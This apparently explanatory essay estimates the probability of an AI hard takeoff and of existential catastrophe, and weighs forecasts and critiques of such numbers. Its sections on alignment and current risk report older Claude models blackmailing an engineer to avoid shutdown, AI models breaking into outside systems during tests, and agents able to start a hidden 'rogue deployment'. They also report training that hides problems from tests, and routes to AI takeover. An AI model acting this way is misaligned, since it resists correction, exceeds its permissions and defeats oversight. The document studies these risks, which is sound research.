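The event in this study was narrower than the usual definition of existential catastrophe. It covered only human extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but machines permanently make all the important decisions wouldn't count. AI Impacts' question about "disempowerment" might include that future, which is one reason not to compare its 5% directly with the sceptics'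 0.12%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. They estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress were even less useful. If that is right, several more years of impressive AI won't settle the argument about catastrophe.

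So the two sides weren't mainly disagreeing about the next few years, and they didn't disagree much about human-level AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median year by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

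This looks like a disagreement about takeoff. The sceptics expected AI to match people at nearly all useful thinking this century, and people to remain in charge for at least 350 years after that. They thought AI would take much longer to develop abilities far beyond ours, that machines would rarely develop goals that led to human extinction, that killing everyone would be hard even for a very advanced AI, and that society would respond well to the dangers. Someone confident of all this could accept METR's latest results and still give catastrophe a tiny probability.

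The groups were much closer on the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human wellbeing. The median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Many of the sceptics also considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

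Part of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when people arrived. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. Each side was arguing from its own preferred reference class, which is what Freitas-Groff's critics complain about, and eight weeks of discussion didn't settle which was right.

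One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. This may be sensible, since a respected colleague who changes position has probably learned something, but it also means that eleven estimates from one group are much less informative than eleven independent opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose participants who strongly disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how opinion is spread among experts in general.

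### Too slow about AI, and sometimes too fast

Forecasters have no track record on hard takeoffs, but they do have one on AI. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared about 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd belongs to one of the Forecasting Research Institute's panels, and his own forecasts for the first two rows below were already higher than most.

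| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

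The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026.

These results are a good reason to expect the next AI milestones earlier than the panels' medians, including the Institute's 2050, but a much weaker reason to raise estimates of a hard takeoff. A forecaster can predict that AI will reach some level decades later than it does and still be right about how long the next stage takes. The same forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic growth by now. Powerful AI had less immediate effect than people might have expected from its test scores, which is roughly what the 2023 sceptics predicted,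 though on a much longer timescale.

The more aggressive forecasters overestimated the pace of progress, though by less than others underestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But *AI 2027* underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were also a little too optimistic, and that a good rule was to allow six to 18 months for whatever they expected in six.

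The AI Futures Project was nearly right about 2025 and 2026, but that doesn't show it is right about 2027. Its earlier predictions mostly extended visible trends, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the trend itself to change. The new forecast can be tested soon. If companies don't deliberately slow down and still need their human researchers at the start of 2028, all its authors will have been too early, and their estimates for later events should carry somewhat less weight. If AI has replaced those researchers by then, the panels that gave dates around 2050 will have been much further off.

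## From a takeoff to an existential catastrophe

A hard takeoff would leave the world with AI far more capable than people. Any harm would depend on what that AI pursued, who controlled it and how much it could do outside a data centre. The probability of an existential catastrophe *given* a hard takeoff covers only these later steps, so it could be high even if a hard takeoff is very unlikely.

### Fast can end well and slow can end badly

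If the AI pursued its makers' goals, and those goals were decent, a few weeks of runaway progress might bring medical cures forward by decades. A slow takeoff could still go wrong. Over forty years, people might hand decisions to machines in steps that each seemed sensible, then find that they couldn't regain control. Or a government could use steadily improving surveillance to make itself impossible to remove. Either would be an existential catastrophe if humanity never recovered.

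In many accounts of superintelligence, machines either eliminate humanity or turn people into gods. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace this story to the science fiction of the 1990s in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), and call it "a scandal" that it still shapes debate. But the origin of an idea is weak evidence against it, and this one predates the 1990s, since I. J. Good published a version in 1965.

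Forethought has a better reason for rejecting the all-or-nothing view. Even if developers solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the aims they intend, people would still have to deal with new weapons and with attempts by whoever controlled the AI to seize power. Some of these problems would arrive before any AI able to solve them. The chance of catastrophe after a takeoff therefore differs from the chance that the AI has the wrong aims.

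### How speed makes each danger worse

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues argue that such an explosion could happen faster than society can adapt, weaken human control of AI, and remove the checks that stop any one group from taking over.

Adapting is hard because many defences depend on slow physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads without help, while a vaccine has to be made in factories and injected by nurses, one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence can both run at machine speed, but in most companies people still have to approve and install the fixes. The order of inventions also matters, because a model that is very good at biology might arrive before the safeguards that would stop people from misusing it.

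Forethought illustrates the pressure on decision-makers by imagining the century after 1925 running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. At the 130-fold pace of a hard takeoff, the crisis would last under two and a half hours. World events wouldn't speed up as much as AI research, but decision-makers would still be under pressure because they wouldn't speed up either.

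Human control weakens as AI takes over the research. People who no longer do the work have fewer chances to notice a fault, and eventually they lose the expertise to fix it. AI systems could monitor each other, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem. They also warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors by building its unwanted aims into them.

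AI systems can also inherit flaws from earlier generations in a slow takeoff, but people have more time to inspect each system. With ten generations, they would have two years to examine each one in a twenty-year takeoff, but about a day and a half in a two-week takeoff. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of picking up a serious flaw. If inspectors catch none of these flaws, the chance that at least one remains after ten generations is about 18%. If they catch 90% of them, the chance is about 2%.

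Concentrated power is a danger even if AI is aligned. Courts, companies and countries restrain each other only while none of them can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre the rest. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first, so fear of a takeoff could cause a war even if the takeoff never came. Inside a country, officials with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade or threaten key decision-makers. A dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it never ends, but rulers who have automated the army and the civil service need the cooperation of far fewer people to stay in power.

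Chan and colleagues also give reasons why severe harm might not follow. Their argument covers intelligence explosions lasting weeks or months, and most of the protections work less well when the explosion lasts only weeks.

| Mitigating factor | How well it would work in a takeoff lasting weeks |
|---|---|
| AI may become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general | Useful as a warning beforehand, but little help once the takeoff begins |
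| New technology needs experiments, supply chains and official approval | Still strong, except where an AI can do harm with technology that already exists |
| AI can speed up safety research as well | Helps only if people can check the results in time or have good reason to trust the AI |
| Rivals may acquire similar AI, which preserves a balance of power | Weak, because the leader could finish before the others begin |
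| Some fields favour defence over attack | Depends on whether the defences are already in place |

A hard takeoff would harm the balance of power most. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about four months. That gap is modest at today's pace, but in a two-week takeoff, a competitor four months behind would still have roughly human-level AI when the leader's was far beyond it.

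### Whether human values are a small target

The Scary Idea, which Goertzel disputed in 2010, holds that most possible minds would not share human values, and that even a small difference from those values could be fatal. For example, a century in a coma would satisfy the literal wish for a very long life without giving the person what they wanted.

A rough calculation shows why the complexity of human values matters. Suppose a good future depends on an AI getting twenty things right, such as freedom, honesty and the avoidance of pain, and training has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all twenty right is only 36%. Whether the remaining 64% of cases are catastrophes depends on how fragile human values are. If they are fragile, a powerful AI might sacrifice whatever it had missed to get more of the rest. If they are robust, the future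 might be somewhat worse than it could have been but still well worth having.

Goertzel, in his essay for the IEET, thought human values were robust. They have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing alongside AI. He also thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind might feel a connection with other beings that would discourage it from crushing them, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

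People know their values mostly by feel, so Goertzel expected AI to learn them by interacting with people rather than from a precise definition. He admitted that this makes guarantees difficult. He also strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be partly unpredictable.

The variety of human values is good evidence that a future can be valuable without matching one exact set of values. It is weaker evidence about machines, because even people who disagree about almost everything feel pain and need company, and machines may not. A human culture that cared about neither pain nor company would be much stranger than any in history.

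The claim about most possible minds is less relevant than it seemed in 2010, because developers don't choose minds at random. They train today's models on a vast amount of human writing before teaching them how to behave, so the models start with a lot of information about what people value. That information doesn't guarantee that a model will act on those values, and the same writing also contains many villains, including machines.

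The small-target problem has a modern version, however. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could still end up with different values. The same examples of good behaviour therefore fit more than one set of values, and a developer who sees only the behaviour can't be sure which set a model has learned. Encouragingly, the experiment also gives developers a way to influence which values a model learns.

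### What alignment training carries over

A hard takeoff would make alignment much harder, because people would be relying on aims they had tested in one system to persist in a far more capable one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a much smaller version of this problem at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, some older Claude models would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted a fix that also worked in situations unlike those in training.

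They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. The best training set showed a model advising users about their ethical dilemmas, with no AI facing temptation itself. It worked as well as the largest set of temptation examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and did best on a broader test of misbehaviour.

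In another experiment, they used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results are evidence against the bleakest version of the small-target argument, because models that learned the reasons for good behaviour applied them in quite different settings.

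Training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so it hid the problem more than it fixed it. A company under pressure to finish a model could hide a problem this way without meaning to. The older models also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of their good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still gave somewhat different answers when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believes.

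Kutasov and colleagues don't think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and they call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models. The step from advising a user to resisting blackmail is also far smaller than the step from a model people have tested to one that its predecessors have just designed.

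### Why the current risk is low

In 2026, AI models from more than one company broke into real outside computer systems during security tests, according to Chan and colleagues and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). None of these break-ins came close to an existential catastrophe, and the reason is important for estimating what would happen after a takeoff.

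Anthropic concluded in August that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed that it was probably right, but they attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

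Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their reasoning matters more here than their conclusion, because a hard takeoff would remove the limits on capability that were their main reason for considering the risk low.

Those limits were already fairly loose. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. But the 38 software tasks it used weren't hard enough to find the limits of the model's abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running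 on their own without people knowing. Such a deployment falls far short of taking over the world, though the agents' motives were not what prevented them from going further.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the company's safeguards as "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the company knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in some situations. If a model had bad aims in every situation and nobody knew, the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to work. The case for safety therefore depends heavily on a separate claim that such hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly with scale, and a hard takeoff would be an extreme case of such a change.

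Better testing might reduce the uncertainty, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI would try to take control. It is hard to tell whether training improves models' aims or just teaches them to do well on tests of those aims. So the existing evidence supports a low estimate of the danger from mid-2026 models, but provides very little reason to extend that estimate to the systems a takeoff would produce.

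### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI with terrible aims would still need a way to act on them. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer and colleagues at the policy research institute RAND Corporation, examines nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate as possible ways. It starts from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival.

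People are hard to exterminate because they are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of the population would still leave about 800,000 people, some of them in remote places. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors too. Extremely potent greenhouse gases might make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but someone would have to manufacture them on an industrial scale. Vermeer and colleagues couldn't rule out extinction by AI, but they concluded that it would be immensely difficult and wouldn't happen by accident. The AI would need the goal of causing extinction. It would also have to gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep itself running after the people who maintained it were gone.

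This is a good answer to anyone who treats extinction as an automatic result of superintelligence. A machine that can improve its software in two weeks can't necessarily build factories that fast, and a slow attack leaves time to resist. But the RAND study could only consider methods that people already understand, and an AI far beyond us might find others. That possibility deserves some, but limited, weight. An argument that fills any gap with an undiscovered weapon starts to resemble Goertzel's scenario in which aliens eat us when we reach an IQ of 333.

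An existential catastrophe can also happen without extinction. The 800,000 survivors might never rebuild civilisation. An AI could also take permanent control while leaving billions of people alive, perhaps by seizing the world's computers, armies and electricity. The difficulty of killing everyone offers little protection against such a takeover.

### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object more broadly to the idea that a jump in AI would quickly transform the world. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep improving fast, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how soon AI affects society. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025),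 published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, about how slowly AI spreads into work where mistakes are dangerous.

On this view, AI companies' leaders and some of their fiercest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, so the critics concentrate on slowing AI down and neglect the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences, with alignment as just one of them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences.

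Slow institutions can delay or block anything that needs their permission. A hospital can refuse to let an AI prescribe drugs, and an army can refuse to let one fire missiles. But an AI or a criminal can break into a computer without permission, and clinical trials delay cures by years without delaying diseases. Kapoor and colleagues see institutional slowness as a limit on AI's effects, while Forethought sees it as the reason society might respond too late. Both are right about different harms, and the balance depends on how much an AI could accomplish without anyone's approval. The more power people have given to AI before a takeoff, the less their institutions could do to restrain it.

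Resilience is valuable whichever side is right. Spare vaccine factories, secure software and power grids that people can run by hand would help against misaligned AI, human attackers and ordinary accidents. But they take years to build, so a society facing a hard takeoff would have only those it had already built.

### What raises or lowers the probability

A hard takeoff would be evidence about the danger that follows it. It would show that chip shortages and slow experiments hadn't held back AI research as many people expected. Anyone counting on similar bottlenecks to limit the damage would then have somewhat less reason to trust them. The evidence would be weaker for physical bottlenecks, such as the supply of steel, because finding a better algorithm doesn't depend on them.

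The AI's aims at the start of the takeoff probably matter most. Catastrophe would be much less likely if developers had shown that good aims survive from one generation to the next, using audits they hadn't trained the models to pass. It would be more likely if each system designed the next and nobody could check the result. Experiments like those of Kutasov and colleagues give some reason for hope, but nobody has tested their methods on a jump in ability close to that of a hard takeoff.

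Secrecy and a large lead would raise the probability of catastrophe, because outsiders couldn't intervene and whoever held the lead might not be trustworthy even if their AI was. An AI that already ran weapons, power grids or much of a government would be more dangerous than one confined to a research cluster. Early detection would lower the probability if somebody had the authority and the technical means to stop the process. Defences already in place when the takeoff began would also lower it.

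These considerations limit which probability estimates are consistent with one another, though they don't establish a single estimate. Speed worsens all three dangers that Chan and colleagues describe, so anyone who accepts their argument should think catastrophe more likely after a hard takeoff than after human-level AI in general. Bostrom reportedly put the general probability at about 20% if human-level AI arrived this century. Someone who shares that estimate should put the probability of catastrophe after a hard takeoff above 20%. Their probability for extinction alone should be lower than for catastrophe, perhaps much lower, because an AI could take permanent control without overcoming most of the difficulties that the RAND researchers found in killing everyone.

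## How to build an estimate and how far to trust it

Suppose that in December 2026 a scientist wants to estimate the probability of a hard takeoff. Nobody has data on hard takeoffs, so she starts with a broader event that has better evidence, then narrows it. Every number she chooses herself is illustrative, and anyone who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

### The event, the date and a starting point

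The broader event is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. She asks whether one will begin by the end of 2036, assuming that no war, ban or deliberate slowdown stops AI research first. If she thought such a stop had a 20% chance, she would have to multiply all her results by 0.8.

Next she chooses the probability she would give without any growth model. The history of technology suggests about a 1% chance of a large jump in any given decade, but few past technologies helped improve themselves. AI researchers gave roughly even odds to the argument for a tenfold acceleration, but they were asked to assume that AI was already doing nearly all research. She picks 10%, though someone else could defend 3% or 30%.

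### Allowing for a faulty model

Then she turns to the growth models. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated draws. He warns that this isn't a probability, but she chooses to treat it as one. The figure also has no date, so she is assuming that companies will have automated enough research by 2036.

Other inputs give a very different figure. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fits a smooth curve to a published range for r, the returns to research effort. The curve gives a 74% chance that r is above 1, the threshold for an explosion. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research from the start, the median wait for runaway growth is about 17 months, though 15% of cases take more than five years. Li and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast.

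Whichever figure she uses, the model behind it might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only if its argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

They wrote about very small risks, where the last term can outweigh everything else. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster if the report is flawed, the overall chance is about one in a million. One in a thousand may be too low for the chance of a flaw. The safety case for an American particle collider contained a significant flaw that nobody noticed until the machine had been running for five years.

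Ord and colleagues suggest judging the theory, the model and the calculations separately. The scientist gives a probability of 0.8 that the economists' research equation describes AI research well enough. If it does, she gives only 0.77 that Tadepalli's version is adequate, because it leaves out chips for experiments and never reaches full automation. She gives 0.98 that he made no serious mistake in the calculations. A 2% chance of error seems reasonable even for a careful economist, since hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong when lives depend on them. Multiplying the three gives a 0.6 probability that the argument is sound.

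If it isn't, she goes back to her starting point of 10%:

0.49 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.334

Her estimate is now about 33%. Doubt about the model pulls the estimate towards the fallback, so it lowers this one, though it would have raised an estimate of one in a billion. The 10% fallback could be too low. Tadepalli's model leaves out AI with better research judgement than any person, and if the model is wrong for that reason, an explosion is more likely than the model implies. Raising the fallback to 30% would give an estimate of 41%. Keeping it at 10% but replacing the 49% with 74% would give 48%.

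### Updating on measurements

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after seeing evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 33% means odds of about 1 to 2. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the evidence would be if an intelligence explosion were coming, divided by how likely it would be otherwise.

Her evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing a speed-up like this if an explosion is coming, and a 30% chance if one isn't. The speed-up is then twice as likely if an explosion is coming, so her odds double to 1 to 1 and her estimate rises to 50%.

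The likelihood ratio shouldn't be much higher than 2, because a one-time gain or a faster but steady pace would explain the speed-up too, not only an explosion. Li and colleagues worked out how hard it is to tell acceleration from steady growth under ideal conditions, where an observer sees every advance and knows both the original pace and how fast it would rise in an explosion. If each advance doubles software quality and the first takes 4.5 months on average, their formulas give a typical likelihood ratio of about 2.3 after five doublings, which take about 14 months. METR had roughly a year of much messier data, so a ratio of 2 is already fairly on the high side.

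She also has to count evidence that points the other way. Google DeepMind reported that its capabilities index was rising at a steady rate. If that report is 0.8 times as likely when an explosion is coming as when one isn't, the combined ratio is 1.6 and her estimate falls from 50% to 45%. She might reasonably leave the report out, because one company could start accelerating before another, but she should decide that before she sees how it changes her estimate.

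### Counting evidence once

A few days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward, mainly because of that assessment. If the scientist treated the new forecasts as separate evidence, also with a ratio of 2, her estimate would rise from 50% to 67%, even though she had learned almost nothing new. The forecasts show how some well-informed people interpreted METR's results, which is useful to know, but much less useful than a second measurement.

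The overlap is harder to spot when the data are inside a model. Tadepalli's model, for example, already includes METR's time horizons, so someone who starts with his 49% and then doubles the odds because time horizons are rising fast has counted the same trend twice. His model doesn't support that update anyway. Learning the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of its uncertainty about an explosion, because AI's abilities already grow fast enough in most draws.

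A good way to guard against this is to decide in advance what the next piece of evidence would mean. Suppose METR repeats its study in six months. She thinks there is a 60% chance the speed-up will have grown if an explosion is coming, and a 20% chance if not. If it has grown, her estimate of an explosion should rise from 50% to 75%. If it hasn't, her estimate should fall to 33%. She should give growth a 40% chance, so the average of the two new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is the 50% she started with. If either result would raise her estimate, she has made a mistake or should have raised it already.

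Other data could change her estimate further. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of r and could change how much she trusts a model that leaves out experiments.

### From an explosion to a catastrophe

She now needs the chance that an explosion would be fast enough to count as a hard takeoff. Davidson and Houlden came close to estimating this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They simulated what might happen after AI can do all AI research, and got these rough probabilities:

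| Progress, in years at the old pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years | 20% | 10% |

Ten years of progress in four months is on average 30 times the old pace, well below the 130 times of a hard takeoff. One of the most important inputs is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assumed between a million-fold and ten-quadrillion-fold improvement, and said this involved "a fair amount of guesswork". A million-fold limit would allow the 29,000-fold gain that a hard takeoff needs if r is 1.9, but not the 5-trillion-fold gain it needs if r is 1.2.

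The scientist picks 10% for the chance that an explosion becomes a hard takeoff and 30% for the chance that a hard takeoff leads to an existential catastrophe. Her middle estimates are then a 5% chance of a hard takeoff by this route and a 1.5% chance that one happens and leads to an existential catastrophe. The table shows how these estimates change when she changes her inputs.

| | Explosion | Hard takeoff, given an explosion | Catastrophe, given a hard takeoff | Hard takeoff | Hard takeoff and catastrophe |
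|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle inputs | 50% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Explosion less likely | 20% | 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Explosion more likely | 70% | 10% | 30% | 7% | 2.1% |
| Explosions usually slower | 50% | 2% | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Explosions usually faster | 50% | 25% | 30% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Takeoff safer | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Takeoff more dangerous | 50% | 10% | 60% | 5% | 3% |
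| All inputs low | 20% | 2% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| All inputs high | 70% | 25% | 60% | 17.5% | 10.5% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than 250. Both are more plausible than they look because the inputs are connected, like the steps in Nielsen's chain. If AI research turns out to be easy to speed up, an explosion is more likely, and so is a very fast one.

In this example, speed affects the estimate most. Raising it from 2% to 25% multiplies the result by 12.5, while going from the lowest to the highest value for an explosion multiplies it by only 3.5. Most research so far has focused on whether an explosion will happen. Anyone mainly worried about a hard takeoff would probably learn more by studying how short the self-improvement loop can get and how far software can improve on fixed chips.

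The 1.5% also leaves out catastrophes that follow a slower explosion. With the middle inputs, there is a 45% chance of an explosion that isn't a hard takeoff. If slower explosions led to catastrophe only a tenth of the time, they would add 4.5 percentage points to the risk, three times what hard takeoffs contribute. A low probability of a hard takeoff is therefore little reason to think that intelligence explosions in general are safe.

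### The case against using such numbers

Critics could fairly object that the scientist chose nearly everything that went into her answer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) think this is true of every estimate of existential risk from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but they argue that governments shouldn't act on them. In their view, a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and none of them works for existential risk from AI.

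One way to estimate the risk is to extrapolate from past cases. A car insurer can do this because it has records of many similar drivers, and its estimates might change by about 20% if it used a different set of records. Forecasters of AI risk have used the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

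Another way to build an estimate is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can estimate what size would cause a global disaster. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, and nobody has a tested theory of those.

That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Participants mostly explained their answers with the same kinds of stories anyone might tell about superintelligence.

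Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record is no reason to trust their estimates of rare events. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and the difference hardly affects their scores. Identifying the better forecaster with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

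They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because the penalty is unlimited for giving zero probability to something that then happens, but small for overestimating the probability of a rare event.

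### How much of the objection holds

This is a strong case against quoting the scientist's 1.5% as if it were a measurement, especially for her last step, the chance of catastrophe given a hard takeoff. She had no past cases or tested theory to base that estimate on, and no way to score it. A minister who heard "1.5%" without the table of inputs would be badly misled about how much anyone knows.

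A government can't avoid judging the probability by refusing to write it down. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Nobody had large statistical trials to show who was right, but the managers still had to launch or wait, and launching made sense only if the risk was low.

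Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay noticed this and asked how they can know which way a policy would change the risk if nobody can estimate it. They also argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't make the risk any smaller.

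A wide range can also be useful. Someone who is sure only that the probability of a hard takeoff is between 0.4% and 17.5% has ruled out both certainty and a one-in-a-million chance. The range depends on the inputs, but anyone who wants a result outside it has to say which input they reject. For instance, someone who puts the chance at one in a million but accepts the 20% for an explosion would have to believe that only one explosion in 200,000 would be fast enough to count as a hard takeoff.

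The problem with records is also less serious for the earlier steps of her chain. It takes millions of forecasts to show that someone who says 1% should say one in a million, but only a few dozen to show that someone who says 50% should say 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be scored, provided the milestone means something. They cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. But the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams, which is weak evidence of whether AI can do people's jobs.

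The scientist could therefore publish forecasts that people can soon check, such as how much cheaper AI will become to run next year, or how long Anthropic will take to train its next model. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for other risks. If an argument about a disaster also implies how often smaller, more common ones happen, people can check that rate. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that her final number is right, but inaccurate ones would be a reason to lower the 0.6 she assigned to the model's soundness.

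Another reader raised a problem that is harder to solve. AI risk has no natural "do nothing" case to estimate, because people's actions affect it from the start. The chance of an asteroid impact, by contrast, doesn't depend on what people do until they try to deflect the asteroid. Companies work on controlling their AI partly because customers want products that do as they're told, so the scientist, who assumed that nobody stops AI research, would also have to say how much safety work companies do. A government considering a policy needs two estimates, one with the policy and one without, and the difference between them may be even more uncertain than either.

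### A range in place of one number

Some philosophers think a single probability is the wrong way to describe this much uncertainty. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the alternative, a range of probabilities, with an urn of 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a red marble is exactly one third, but the chance of drawing a blue one could be anything from zero to two thirds. Saying "one third" for both would hide how much more we know about the red marbles.

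A person with imprecise probabilities holds a set of probabilities for a claim instead of a single one. The set is like a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion that fits the evidence. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose three members begin with 15%, 33% and 50% for an intelligence explosion. If all three accept METR's result as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, they move to 26%, 50% and 67%. All three are now more confident, but the range of their opinions is slightly wider.

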